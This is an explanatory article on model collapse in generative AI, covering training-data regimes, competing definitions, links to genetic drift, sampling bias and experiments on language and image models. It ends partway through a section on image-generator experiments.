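# Model collapse: what happens when AI models are trained on the output of earlier models

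## What is model collapse?

Model collapse is the degradation of generative AI models that train on data produced by earlier models. A generative model is a program that learns from examples, such as sentences or photographs, and then produces new ones of the same kind. When each model's output enters the next model's training data, errors can build up. Rare kinds of examples tend to disappear first, and the output may later become uniform or inaccurate. The subject drew wide attention from 2023, as chatbots and image generators began to fill the web with their output, because developers collect much of their training data there. Researchers still disagree about how serious the danger is, partly because they define the term differently.

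### The loop

A generative model estimates the probability distribution that real data come from. This distribution, $p_{\text{data}}$, is unknown, and it makes some sentences or pictures more likely than others. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes training as adjusting the model's parameters, $\theta$, until its distribution, $p_\theta$, is close to $p_{\text{data}}$. A large language model works one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Sampling from the model means drawing the next token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating.

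A much simpler model shows the loop. Suppose a café has recorded 1,000 orders: 620 coffees, 370 teas and 10 hot chocolates. A model fitted to this record gives the three drinks probabilities of 62%, 37% and 1%. A sample of 1,000 new orders from the model might contain 640 coffees, 353 teas and 7 hot chocolates. A second model, fitted to that sample, gives hot chocolate a probability of 0.7%, and nothing in its training data shows that the figure was once 1%. A third model is then fitted to samples from the second. Each round of fitting and sampling is called a generation.

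*Will GPT models choke on their own exhaust?*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post that announced one of the first papers on model collapse, explains the idea with a musical analogy. In its example, a model trained on Mozart produces output that is a bit like Mozart without the sparkle, which the post calls "Salieri". The post's question is how the fifth or sixth generation will sound if the next model is trained on Salieri, and so on.

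### Tails, test loss and perplexity

The tail of a distribution is made up of its rare examples. In the café, hot chocolate is the tail. In a large body of text, the tail might include a dialect word or a disease that few people have written about. There is no agreed cut-off for how rare an example must be to belong to the tail.

Test loss is a model's average error on real data held back from training. For language models, the usual measure is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the tokens. If a test passage has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the losses are 0.69 and 2.08 (with natural logarithms) and the test loss is their average, 1.39.

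Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so it is 4 in this example. A model that spread its probability evenly over four candidates at every step would get the same score, so one can read perplexity as an effective number of choices. Lower is better. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) started with a small language model that had a perplexity of 115 on a collection of Wikipedia text. They then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on that collection, and its perplexity fell to 34.

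### What each generation trains on

Whether errors build up depends heavily on what goes into each new training set. Much of the early work assumed replacement, in which each model trains only on the output of the one before, so only the first model trains on human data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) considered this unrealistic because training sets grow in practice. Meta's Llama models, for example, went from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then to 15 trillion, presumably with a mix of old and new material, both human and synthetic. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore studied accumulation, in which synthetic data are added to all the earlier data.

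With accumulation, every model needs a bigger training run than the last. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, added subsampling, a regime with a fixed computing budget. The pool keeps growing, but each model trains on a fixed-size random sample of it. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied a loop with fresh human data, in which new samples from the original source arrive at every generation. They had in mind a developer who scrapes the web again for each model and finds both real and synthetic items.

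The papers number the rounds differently. Shumailov and colleagues start at 0 for the model trained on the original human data, while Alemohammad and colleagues start at 1. The table also starts at 1, and it assumes that the original human dataset has 1,000 items, as does each model's output.

| Regime | What generation 3 trains on | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1,000 items from model 2 | None |
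| Accumulation | The 1,000 original human items, 1,000 from model 1 and 1,000 from model 2 | One third |
| Subsampling | 1,000 items drawn at random from those same 3,000 | About one third |
| Fresh human data | 1,000 items from model 2 and, say, 500 newly collected human items | One third here; it depends on how many new items arrive |

Under accumulation, all the human items stay in the training data, but their share falls to a third at generation 3 and a tenth at generation 10, and approaches zero as the loop continues. The share falls the same way under subsampling, and any particular human item is less and less likely to enter the next training set. Fresh human data can add things that the original data missed. If the café's first record happened to contain no order for mint tea, keeping that record will not bring mint tea back, but another week of real orders might.

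Intermediate arrangements are common. Alemohammad and colleagues have a "synthetic augmentation loop", a near relative of accumulation, in which a fixed set of human data stays in every training set next to the synthetic data. Shumailov and colleagues cover many such cases with one formula for the distribution behind the next dataset:

$$p_{i+1} = \alpha_i\,p_{\theta_{i+1}} + \beta_i\,p_i + \gamma_i\,p_0$$

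Here, $p_{\theta_{i+1}}$ is the newly fitted model, $p_i$ is the distribution behind the previous dataset, and $p_0$ is the original source. The weights $\alpha_i$, $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are never negative and add up to 1. Pure replacement means $\alpha_i = 1$ in every round. A positive $\gamma_i$ means that each round includes some material from the original source.

### Where the idea comes from

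Research on model collapse began with two preprints in 2023. In one of them, *The Curse of Recursion*, Ilia Shumailov and five co-authors gave model collapse its name. They asked what would happen to later versions of GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, once such models had written much of the text online, and they reported the effect in simple statistical models as well as in neural networks.

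Alemohammad and colleagues first posted their paper that July. They worked mainly with image generators and chose the name Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, by analogy with mad cow disease. They formally define a sequence of models as MAD if the expected distance between the model's distribution and the real one grows with each generation. Richard Baraniuk, a co-author, says in Rice Magazine's *AI’s Mad Loops* that his group finds MAD the more apt term, but "model collapse" is the term in general use.

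Shumailov and colleagues published a later version of The Curse of Recursion in *Nature* in July 2024. That version defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which data produced by one generation of models pollute the next generation's training set, and it distinguishes early collapse from late collapse. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails. The café's model stops producing hot chocolate, which was only 1% of orders, so someone glancing at a page of its output would probably not notice. In late collapse, the model settles on a distribution that has little in common with the original and often has much less variance, as when nearly every order is coffee.

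The 2023 preprint described late collapse differently, as the stage in which the model "entangles different modes" of the original distribution. A mode is a peak or cluster in the data. An image model that blurred cats and dogs into one intermediate animal would fit this description well, but its pictures might still vary a good deal. The two versions of the paper therefore don't describe quite the same thing.

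### Eight definitions

In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) went through 28 publications by hand and recorded what each one counted as collapse. Many gave no explicit definition. Together, the publications used eight definitions, which fall loosely into three families. The numbers in the table come from that paper.

| Family | Model collapse has occurred if... |
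|---|---|
| Rising test loss | (1) test loss rises fast and catastrophically |
| | (2) test loss is at all higher than it would be with real data alone |
| | (3) test loss grows without bound as the generations go on |
| Deformed distribution | (4) variance or diversity shrinks towards zero |
| | (6) some modes of the real data vanish or run together |
| | (7) the tail of the real data disappears |
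| | (8) the models produce things that the real distribution does not contain |
| Changed scaling law | (5) test loss no longer falls with added data in the way that it does for real data |

The last row needs some explanation. A scaling law is an empirical rule for how fast test loss drops as developers enlarge the model or the dataset. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) is the source of the idea that collapse is a change in this rule. On that view a model trained partly on synthetic data need not be worse than its predecessor. It is enough that the next million examples bring a smaller improvement than a million real ones would have brought. (Schaeffer and colleagues also list this definition among the deformed distributions in their text, though their diagram gives it a family of its own.)

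Some of the definitions imply others. Loss that grows without bound will eventually exceed the loss from real data alone, so anything that collapses under definition 3 also collapses under definition 2, but the reverse does not hold. Definitions from different families are even less closely linked. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in linear regression under replacement, the error grows without bound while the variance does not vanish.

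A hypothetical example shows how much judgments about whether a model has collapsed can differ. Suppose a laboratory trains a series of models, adding each one's output to the existing data before training the next. It tests each model on 1,000 real passages of equal length, of which 990 are ordinary and 10 deal with rare subjects. The first model has a loss of 2.00 on the ordinary passages and 5.00 on the rare ones, so its overall test loss is 0.99 × 2.00 + 0.01 × 5.00 = 2.03. By the fifth generation, the loss is 2.05 on the ordinary passages and 8.00 on the rare ones, so the overall test loss is 2.11. It stays at that level in all later generations.

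Under definition 2 this model has collapsed, because its loss has risen from 2.03 to 2.11. Under definition 3 it has not, because the loss has levelled off. Nor has it collapsed under definition 1, since few people would call a 4% rise catastrophic. The collapse is most severe under definition 7, because the loss on rare passages has risen by 3, which means the model now gives each of their tokens, on a geometric average, about a twentieth of its former probability. The remaining definitions require other measurements. For instance, definition 4 requires looking at the variety of the samples, and definition 5 requires repeating the experiment with datasets of several sizes.

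If the loss on ordinary passages had instead fallen to 1.96 while the loss on rare ones rose to 8.00, the test loss would have ended at 2.02, slightly better than at the start. There would then be no harm under any definition in the first family, even though the model would be just as bad on rare subjects. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore separate population risk, the expected loss over the whole real distribution, from tail risk, the expected loss over its rare cases only. Most of the dispute about whether accumulation prevents collapse concerns population risk. A proof that population risk stays bounded rules out collapse under definition 3 but does not settle whether it occurs under definition 7.

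One such disagreement concerns an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, who trained a series of image generators on photographs of faces. They scored each generator by its Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones. When they added synthetic data to a fixed real dataset, the score got worse for several generations and then levelled off. They concluded that the real data had only delayed degradation, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difference between definitions 2 and 3, in which case both sides read the graph correctly.

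The meaning can also shift within a single paper. In the language-model experiment of *The Curse of Recursion*, perplexity rose at first and then settled above the first model's level, which is not collapse under definition 3. The paper still reported collapse because later generations had begun to produce text that the original model would never have produced (definition 8). Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for "notably worsening error" in their experiments and for error that goes to infinity, however slowly, in their theory. A loss that grows without bound but too slowly to matter is collapse only in the second sense. Kazdan and colleagues, who found something like this in one simple statistical model, prefer what they call the literal meaning, deterioration to the point of uselessness.

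Claims to have solved model collapse share this ambiguity. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes mitigating MADness, its term for model collapse, from preventing it. A method mitigates MADness if the models get worse than the first generation but only up to some limit, and prevents it if they end up no worse than the first generation. Many techniques said to "avoid" model collapse only mitigate it in this sense.

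Listing the definitions has not led researchers to agree on one. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still lacks a general definition, and *Context Collapse* (2026) reproduces the list as a reference. *Position* (2026), a different paper from the one by Schaeffer and colleagues, discusses the threat to low-resource communities. It acknowledges that it, too, switches between definitions, but argues that these communities would plausibly suffer most under any of them.

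### Mode collapse and catastrophic forgetting

Model collapse is easily confused with mode collapse and catastrophic forgetting, which are both older terms. Mode collapse usually means that a generative model fails to reproduce some of the kinds of example in its training data. It happens within a single training run and doesn't require synthetic data. Catastrophic forgetting happens when a model trains on a series of tasks and learning a new one overwrites what it learned for the earlier ones. In model collapse, the task can stay the same while the data deteriorate.

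Whether model collapse is distinct from forgetting is debatable. Xie and Hu distinguish them firmly, because interference between tasks causes forgetting, while the reuse of a model's own output causes collapse. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines forgetting so broadly that it includes any change in a model's predictions caused by training on its own output. Under this definition, explaining the degradation as forgetting is tautological, as the paper itself states.

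## Why do rare cases disappear first?

Rare cases disappear first because a finite sample can easily miss them. Common cases turn up in every sample, so chance alters their frequencies only a little. When each model trains only on the previous model's output, whatever one generation's sample misses is lost permanently. This loss doesn't require a bias toward common cases, although such a bias makes it much faster.

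### Losing items one sample at a time

Suppose that the data consist of separate items, such as words or drinks, and that each model copies the frequencies in its training set exactly. Such a model makes no errors in fitting, so only the sampling can cause a loss. If an item has probability $q$, a single draw misses it with probability $1-q$, and $M$ independent draws all miss it with probability

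$$(1-q)^M \approx e^{-Mq}.$$

$Mq$ is the expected number of copies in the sample. In the café, hot chocolate has a probability of 1%, so a sample of 1,000 orders should contain about 10 hot chocolates. The chance that it contains none is about 1 in 23,000. A drink with a probability of 0.1% has only one expected copy and a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round.

Items that stay in the sample also change in frequency, and rare ones change more relative to their share. The standard deviation of an item's share is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/M}$. For coffee this is 1.5 percentage points on a share of 62%, which hardly matters. For hot chocolate it is 0.3 points on a share of 1%, or almost a third of that share.

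Once an item is missing from a dataset, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so no later sample can contain it. An item that survives one round can still be lost in the next, and its new probability depends on how many copies were sampled.

One can follow this risk over many rounds. Take an item with $q = 1/M$, so that one copy is expected in each dataset, and let $x_n$ be the probability that it has disappeared by generation $n$. When $M$ is large, each copy in one dataset leaves $k$ copies in the next with probability $e^{-1}/k!$, which is one copy on average. The item disappears within $n+1$ rounds only if the descendants of all $k$ copies disappear within the remaining $n$ rounds, which happens with probability $x_n^k$. Adding up the possibilities gives

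$$x_{n+1} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-1}}{k!}\,x_n^k = e^{x_n-1}, \qquad x_0 = 0.$$

The first five values are 0.37, 0.53, 0.63, 0.69 and 0.73, so about half of the losses over five generations happen in the first. The rate then falls because the surviving items tend to have several copies.

An item with $c$ expected copies disappears only if $c$ nearly independent lines of descent all die out, so its probability of loss is $x_n^c$. The table shows the results for datasets much larger than $c$.

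| Expected copies in the first dataset | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 5 | Gone after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4% | 82% |
| 100 | Almost never | Almost never | 14% |

Sampling does not, on average, reduce the share of rare items. If a model gives an item probability $q$, the item's expected share of the next dataset is also $q$. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves the same for the combined share of any group of rare words. On average, the copies that some rare items lose are offset by the copies that other rare items gain.

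If 1,000 rare words are each expected to occur once in a text of 100,000 words, together they make up 1% of the text. After five generations of replacement, about 730 of them have disappeared. The other 270 or so still make up about 1% of the text, because they now occur nearly four times each on average. A researcher who measured only the total share of rare words would therefore find almost no change.

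If the loop runs long enough, one item fills the whole dataset, and nothing can change after that. Hot chocolate's share is then either 0% or 100%. Its expected share is still 1%, so it has a 1% chance of being the item that remains. Shumailov and colleagues use this discrete model to show how early and late collapse can come from one process.

### The same process in genetics

Biologists worked out much of this mathematics in the 1920s and 1930s while studying genetic drift. The standard description of drift, the Wright-Fisher model, is named after Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher and has a population of fixed size whose generations don't overlap. Each gene in the new generation is a copy of one picked at random from the previous generation, so a gene can leave several copies or none. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, describes the model as neutral, meaning that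 every allele (version of a gene) has an equal chance to reproduce. The model leaves out selection and mutation.

The genetic process carries over to training data, with the dataset as the population and each kind of item as an allele. In both cases, each generation consists of $M$ draws, with replacement, from the frequencies of the previous generation. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Riis and Gilestro, 2026) describes the match as exact for models that copy frequencies without error.

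The comparison with genetic drift is older than the debate about chatbots. Gilestro traces it to work from 2012 on chains of learners. Before then, Baxter, Blythe and McKane had modelled how competing word forms spread, and in *Exact Solution of the Multi-Allelic Diffusion Model* their model turned out to be the one that geneticists used for drift.

Genetics also supplies a convenient measure of diversity, called heterozygosity, which is the probability that two items drawn at random from the model are different. If the item probabilities are $p_i$, it is $H = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. Two draws from a newly fitted model trace back to the same training example with probability $1/M$, in which case they must match. Otherwise they trace back to two separate draws from the previous model. The expected diversity therefore falls by a factor of $1 - 1/M$ per generation:

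$$\mathbb{E}[H_n] = H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^n.$$

With 1,000 orders per generation, the café's expected diversity score falls by only about 10% in 100 generations. Over the same period, hot chocolate has roughly an 82% chance of disappearing. Coffee and tea account for nearly all of the score, so losing anything else barely changes it.

### Bell curves that narrow and wander

The counting argument applies better to words than to images. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) points out that the space of possible images is almost continuous, so a model can still generate combinations missing from its training data, and no output is ever strictly lost. Theorists usually replace the list of items with a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, whose tails never reach zero but become negligible as the variance shrinks.

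The loop is as before. Each generation estimates a mean and a variance from $M$ samples and then draws $M$ new samples from the resulting curve. Shumailov and colleagues prove a theorem about this loop. The original data can come from any distribution $\mathcal{D}_0$, as long as the sample has some variance, and the estimates are unbiased, which for the variance means dividing by $M-1$. With a fixed sample size, as $n \to \infty$,

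$$\Sigma_n \to 0 \ \text{ almost surely}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{W}_2^2\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_n,\Sigma_n),\,\mathcal{D}_0\big)\right] \to \infty.$$

Here $\mu_n$ and $\Sigma_n$ are the mean and covariance of the fitted curve, and "almost surely" means with probability 1. $\mathbb{W}_2$ is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. So the curve narrows to a point, and its expected squared distance from the original grows without limit.

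It is tempting to conclude that the distance grows because the curve narrows. Schaeffer and colleagues show that these are two separate effects. If the original distribution is also Gaussian, and there is only one dimension, the squared distance is

$$\mathbb{W}_2^2 = (\mu_n-\mu_0)^2 + (\sigma_n-\sigma_0)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. As $\sigma_n$ goes to zero, the second term approaches $\sigma_0^2$, which is finite. (Schaeffer and colleagues give its limit as zero. This is a slip, but their argument only needs the term to stay bounded.) The growth has to come from the first term. Each new mean misses the previous one by a random amount with variance $\sigma_n^2/M$, and these misses accumulate. The expected squared distance between the means is $n\sigma_0^2/M$, so it increases steadily with the number of generations, much as the error does in linear regression under replacement.

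That last formula relies on the expected variance staying at $\sigma_0^2$ forever, even though the variance is certain to shrink to zero. Both statements are true because the average over many runs differs greatly from a typical run. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is 1. Suppose, as an exaggerated example, that the factor is either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. After two generations, the variance is 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 or 0.25 times its original value. The average of these four is exactly 1, but three of them are below 1, because one increase and one decrease together leave only 75% of the variance.

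With $M = 100$, the factor is usually much closer to 1, and the average of its logarithm is about $-1/99$. The typical variance therefore falls roughly as $e^{-n/99}$, to 36% of its original value after 100 generations, 0.6% after 500 and about 0.004% after 1,000. But after 1,000 generations, roughly 1% of runs still have a larger variance than they started with, and in a few it is so vastly larger that the average across runs stays at its original level.

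Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, plot 25 runs with 100 samples per generation. The standard deviation falls toward zero in every run, while the means settle at different values. They also prove that the mean settles with probability 1. As the distribution narrows, each new estimate of the mean tends to be closer to the previous one, so the mean drifts less.

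A developer applying the theorem to a real series of models has only one run, and in a single run the Wasserstein distance almost always levels off. It goes to infinity only as an average over many runs.

Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, narrowing alone would be enough to make the loss diverge. A very narrow curve gives almost no probability density to most real data, so in this model the test loss goes to infinity in almost every run. With $M = 100$ and an original variance of 1, the loss starts at 1.42 and typically exceeds 75 after 500 generations, even if the mean hasn't moved. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that narrowing doesn't cause the divergence in the theorem, but only because the theorem uses Wasserstein distance.

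### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three sources of error and regard sampling noise, which they call statistical approximation error, as the primary one. This error shrinks as the sample grows and would vanish if the sample were infinite.

Functional expressivity error arises when the chosen type of model cannot represent the data. Suppose a dataset of heights has one peak for small children and another for adults. A single bell curve fitted to it will give too much probability to the heights in between, however much data there is. By itself, this error occurs only in the first model, because the second model is also a bell curve and can match the first one perfectly.

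Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps and tends to reach some solutions rather than others. The choice of training objective can have a similar effect. This error would remain even with infinite data and a model that could represent them. It can recur because every generation may use the same procedure.

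The three sources of error interact. Shumailov and colleagues note that a more expressive model may counteract sampling noise or make it worse. Such a model can follow the true distribution closely, but it can also reproduce the random quirks of its training sample and pass them on to the next model.

Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, tested how much of the loss in a trained network comes from sampling alone. They taught a small neural network to predict sequences that moved between 30 states with fixed probabilities, then repeatedly retrained it on its own predictions, with 100,000 samples per round. They counted a run as collapsed when the first state vanished, which took 311 generations on average over 100 runs. The distribution of times closely matched the prediction from drift. Benati and colleagues conclude that, in their setting,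 sampling noise determines when collapse happens, regardless of the architecture. That conclusion seems too strong for a test of one small network on an easy task, and 100 runs are too few to reveal modest departures from the theory.

Gilestro found that some models collapsed more slowly than drift predicts and others faster. Two kinds of network that generated sequences tended to smooth the distribution, giving some probability to items not in their training data, and they collapsed more slowly. An image generator tended to sharpen the distribution by concentrating on its most common outputs, and it collapsed faster.

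Smoothing weakens the rule that an absent item can never return, but it doesn't restore what the network has lost. Gilestro points out that a smoothing network can keep every item and still have the proportions wrong, and it may include items that were never real. Counting the surviving rare items would then make the model look better than it is.

In text, the loss may affect phrases before words. Riis analyses n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. When a sequence of words drops out of the data, such a model can "back off" to a shorter context. It may still have every word of an unusual phrase in its vocabulary but have lost the longer context that would have led it to reproduce the phrase. The output stays fluent but becomes more generic.

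### Sampling that favours the likely

So far, each dataset has been an honest sample from the model. Developers often prefer a sharper version of the model's distribution, because its likelier outputs tend to look better. A common way to get one is to lower the temperature, $T$. The model then uses the probabilities

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ nothing changes. Below 1, likely items gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones.

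The effect on a Gaussian is simple. Raising its density to the power $1/T$ and rescaling gives another Gaussian with the same mean and with variance $T\sigma^2$. If every generation samples at temperature $T$ and the next model fits the result perfectly, then

$$\sigma_n^2 = T^n\sigma_0^2.$$

At a temperature of 0.9, the variance drops below 1% of its original value after 44 generations. Sampling noise alone typically takes about 450 generations to do the same with 100 samples per generation, and more than 4 million with a million samples. The low-temperature loop still takes 44 generations with a million samples, because a larger dataset averages out random errors but not a consistent bias.

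In the café, a temperature of 0.9 would reduce hot chocolate's share of orders from 1% to about 0.07% in five generations, even without sampling noise, while coffee's share would rise from 62% to 71%. A sample of 1,000 orders would then contain less than one hot chocolate on average, so the drink would soon disappear by chance. Some samplers discard everything below a set probability. With a cutoff of 2%, hot chocolate would disappear in the first round, whatever the size of the dataset.

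Fitting the model can also introduce bias. Gilestro found that adding a temperature to the simple copying model reproduced the behaviour of the image generator that sharpened. In a related test, an image generator trained on its own pictures of handwritten digits went from thirty distinct kinds of picture to one within fifteen generations.

A temperature above 1 biases sampling the other way, towards unlikely outputs. The variance then grows geometrically with each generation, and the output fills up with things that were rare or absent in the original data. Collapse in the sense of lost diversity therefore requires either noise or a bias towards likely outputs, and the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. For their language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations at each step. Their results reflect both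 a biased sampler and finite samples, so they can't be used to measure drift alone.

### How long does collapse take?

Under unbiased sampling, the time an individual item takes to disappear is roughly proportional to its number of copies in the original dataset, so rare items tend to disappear first. Suresh and colleagues show that an item with $c$ copies is still present after $n$ generations with probability at least $1 - e^{-c/n}$. A word with 1,000 copies is almost certain to survive 100 generations and has at least a 63% chance of surviving 1,000.

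Benati and colleagues derive a closely related estimate by treating the generations as continuous time. With $M$ samples per generation, their probability that an item has gone by generation $n$ is

$$e^{-2Mq/n}.$$

For an item with 10 expected copies, this approximation gives an 82% chance of loss within 100 generations, which matches the exact recursion. It is less accurate for the first few generations. For an item with one expected copy, it gives a 14% chance of loss in the first generation, but the true figure is 37%.

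Even with very large samples, the rarest item may disappear within a few dozen generations. For 100 items of unequal probability and a million samples per generation, the predicted average time until the first item disappeared was 46.4 generations, and simulations gave 45.6.

Bell curves take longer when the samples are larger. Suresh and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr(\sigma_n > \epsilon) \le \frac{\sigma_0}{\epsilon}\,e^{-n/(4M-1)},$$

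so the number of generations needed to narrow the curve by a given amount grows at most in proportion to $M$. The bound is cautious. With 100 samples, it guarantees only after about 2,100 generations that the standard deviation has a 95% chance of being below a tenth of its original value, while the typical run gets there after about 450. Suresh and colleagues infer that collapse may be very slow in practice, as long as the models fit their data nearly as well as possible.

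Schaeffer and colleagues consider total collapse in the discrete model, when only one item remains. They state that the expected time to reach it is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures variety, and for $N$ equally likely items it equals $\ln N$. Public text amounts to perhaps a quadrillion tokens ($10^{15}$), and real data have very high entropy. Taking the discrete model at face value, they conclude that people could train trillions of AI models before noticing the onset of collapse.

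The entropy rule is correct when there are only two items. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) derives an average time of this form for two alleles. The rule fails with more than two items, although Schaeffer and colleagues report that their simulations confirmed it.

A standard argument from genetics shows why. Trace every item in the current dataset back to the item it was copied from, and then to that item's source, and so on. Any two lines of descent meet in a given generation with probability $1/M$. While $k$ lines remain, there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs that could meet, so the average wait for the next merger is about $2M/(k(k-1))$ generations. The waits add up to

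$$\sum_{k=2}^{M}\frac{2M}{k(k-1)} = 2M\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right) \approx 2M.$$

After about $2M$ generations, on average, the whole dataset descends from a single original example, so it contains only one kind of item, however many kinds it started with.

An exact comparison is possible as well. *Wright-fisher-like models with constant population size on average* (2017) gives the average time for an item with original share $a$ to take over, given that it does so, as $-2M\frac{1-a}{a}\ln(1-a)$. An item takes over with probability equal to its share, so the average time to total collapse is

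$$-2M\sum_i (1-p_i)\ln(1-p_i).$$

The table compares this with the entropy rule, scaled so that the two agree for two items.

| Equally likely items at the start | Generations by the entropy rule | Generations by the drift formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 × M | 1.4 × M |
| 10 | 4.6 × M | 1.9 × M |
| 1,000 | 13.8 × M | 2.0 × M |
| 50,000 | 21.6 × M | 2.0 × M |

The conclusion about total collapse still holds after the correction. With a quadrillion samples per generation, $2M$ is two quadrillion generations, so there is no practical risk that unbiased sampling will reduce all text to one repeated token. The size of the dataset prevents this, and high entropy contributes almost nothing.

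Losses usually begin in the first few generations even when the dataset is large, so the claim about the onset is wrong. By the recursion for single copies, only about 27% of the examples in the first dataset have any descendants after five generations, and only about 2% after 100, whether the dataset has a thousand samples or a quadrillion. A larger dataset protects any particular item by including more copies of it, but it usually also contains other items that appear only once or twice, and many of those disappear in the first few generations. The long timescale also assumes that samples are drawn from the model's distribution without altering it. At a temperature of 0.9, a bell curve loses 99% of its variance in 44 generations, even with a quadrillion samples in each.

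## What happened when researchers trained models on their own output?

In the main experiments of 2023 and 2024, neural networks trained on their own output lost variety, often within a few generations. Some also lost quality, while others produced items that looked better individually but grew more alike. The losses often came much sooner than they would have from sampling noise alone, in large part because of the choice of sampler.

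### The Wikipedia experiment

In the best-known test, published in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation. They continued this process through generation 9 and ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

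The experiment still used some human text. Shumailov and colleagues report that the prompt blocks came from the original articles in every generation. They also used human-written validation text to choose the best-performing model as the base for later generations, and they note that collapse could be more pronounced in practice.

The researchers trained models in two ways. In the first, the models trained for five epochs (passes through the data), and the later training sets contained no original text. In the second, the models trained for ten epochs, and each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. Performance fell in both, but only slightly in the second. Because the number of epochs also differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping some original data.

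The published perplexities are hard to reconcile. The first fine-tuned model scored 34 on real Wikipedia text. Shumailov and colleagues write that training on generated data then lost some performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This can't mean a rise from 20 to 28, because the score was already 34. If it means an increase of 20 to 28 points, the later models scored between 54 and 62. The graph for this regime has an axis marked from 35 to 60, which would fit most of that range. But Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Position*, read the corresponding graph in the 2023 preprint as levelling off 12.5% to 50% above the first model, or about 38 to 51. For the regime with 10% human data, the axis runs only from 32 to 42.

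On any of these readings, the later models did far better than OPT-125M before fine-tuning, when its perplexity was 115. Even after several rounds of imitation, training on the synthetic articles still made a model much better at predicting real ones.

Shumailov and colleagues used the first fine-tuned model to score passages from later generations and found two changes. The model gave a high probability to more and more of the passages, so the output was becoming more predictable. But a growing minority were passages it would almost never have produced. In one example, the prompt was about medieval church towers. Generation 0 continued with a muddled but relevant passage on revival architecture, generation 5 with a long list of languages, and generation 9 with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

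### What beam search does to the tail

The researchers generated text using beam search with five beams, which explains much of the drift towards predictable text. This method adds possible next tokens to a passage, keeps the five versions with the highest total probability, and repeats the process with those five. At the end it returns the most probable version. Standard beam search involves no chance, so the same prompt always gets the same continuation.

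If the café's model generated single orders in this way, it would produce 1,000 coffees. Hot chocolate would disappear in the first generation, and so would tea, which had been 37% of orders. The Wikipedia experiment avoided such an extreme result because its prompts differed. But when a prompt allowed both a common and an unusual continuation, the procedure strongly favoured the common one.

Beam search also tends to produce repetitive text, so Shumailov and colleagues checked whether repetition was causing the collapse. When they repeated the experiment with a penalty of 2.0 on repeated tokens, perplexity was double that of the original. They concluded that the models were at least as susceptible to collapse without the repetition.

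This rules out repeated phrases as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show what would happen if the training text were sampled from the model's unadjusted probabilities. Ordinary prose often repeats names and common words. A sampler that avoids them must choose less suitable continuations, as Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge, and the next model learns from those. A run at temperature 1 with no repetition penalty would have been a better control.

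### Is a plateau a collapse?

Schaeffer and colleagues call this model collapse only in the sense that later models generated things unlike the original data. Perplexity leveled off, and they see no sign in that result that the loss grew without bound or that the models lost the modes or tail of the original distribution.

They are right about unbounded loss, at least over nine generations. The size of the plateau also depends on the scale, since a rise of between 12.5% and 50% in perplexity, from a starting point of 34, equals only about 3% to 12% in cross-entropy. Still, any lasting rise counts as collapse under the strict definition.

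Their claim about the tail is weaker. They cite the shift towards text to which the first model assigned high probability, but one would also expect that shift if rare passages were disappearing. Settling this would require measuring the loss on rare passages separately.

### Faces and handwritten digits

Alemohammad and colleagues trained their image generators from scratch in each generation and deliberately varied the sampler. Their main tests used StyleGAN2 and a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step. The researchers trained StyleGAN2 on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, and the diffusion model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

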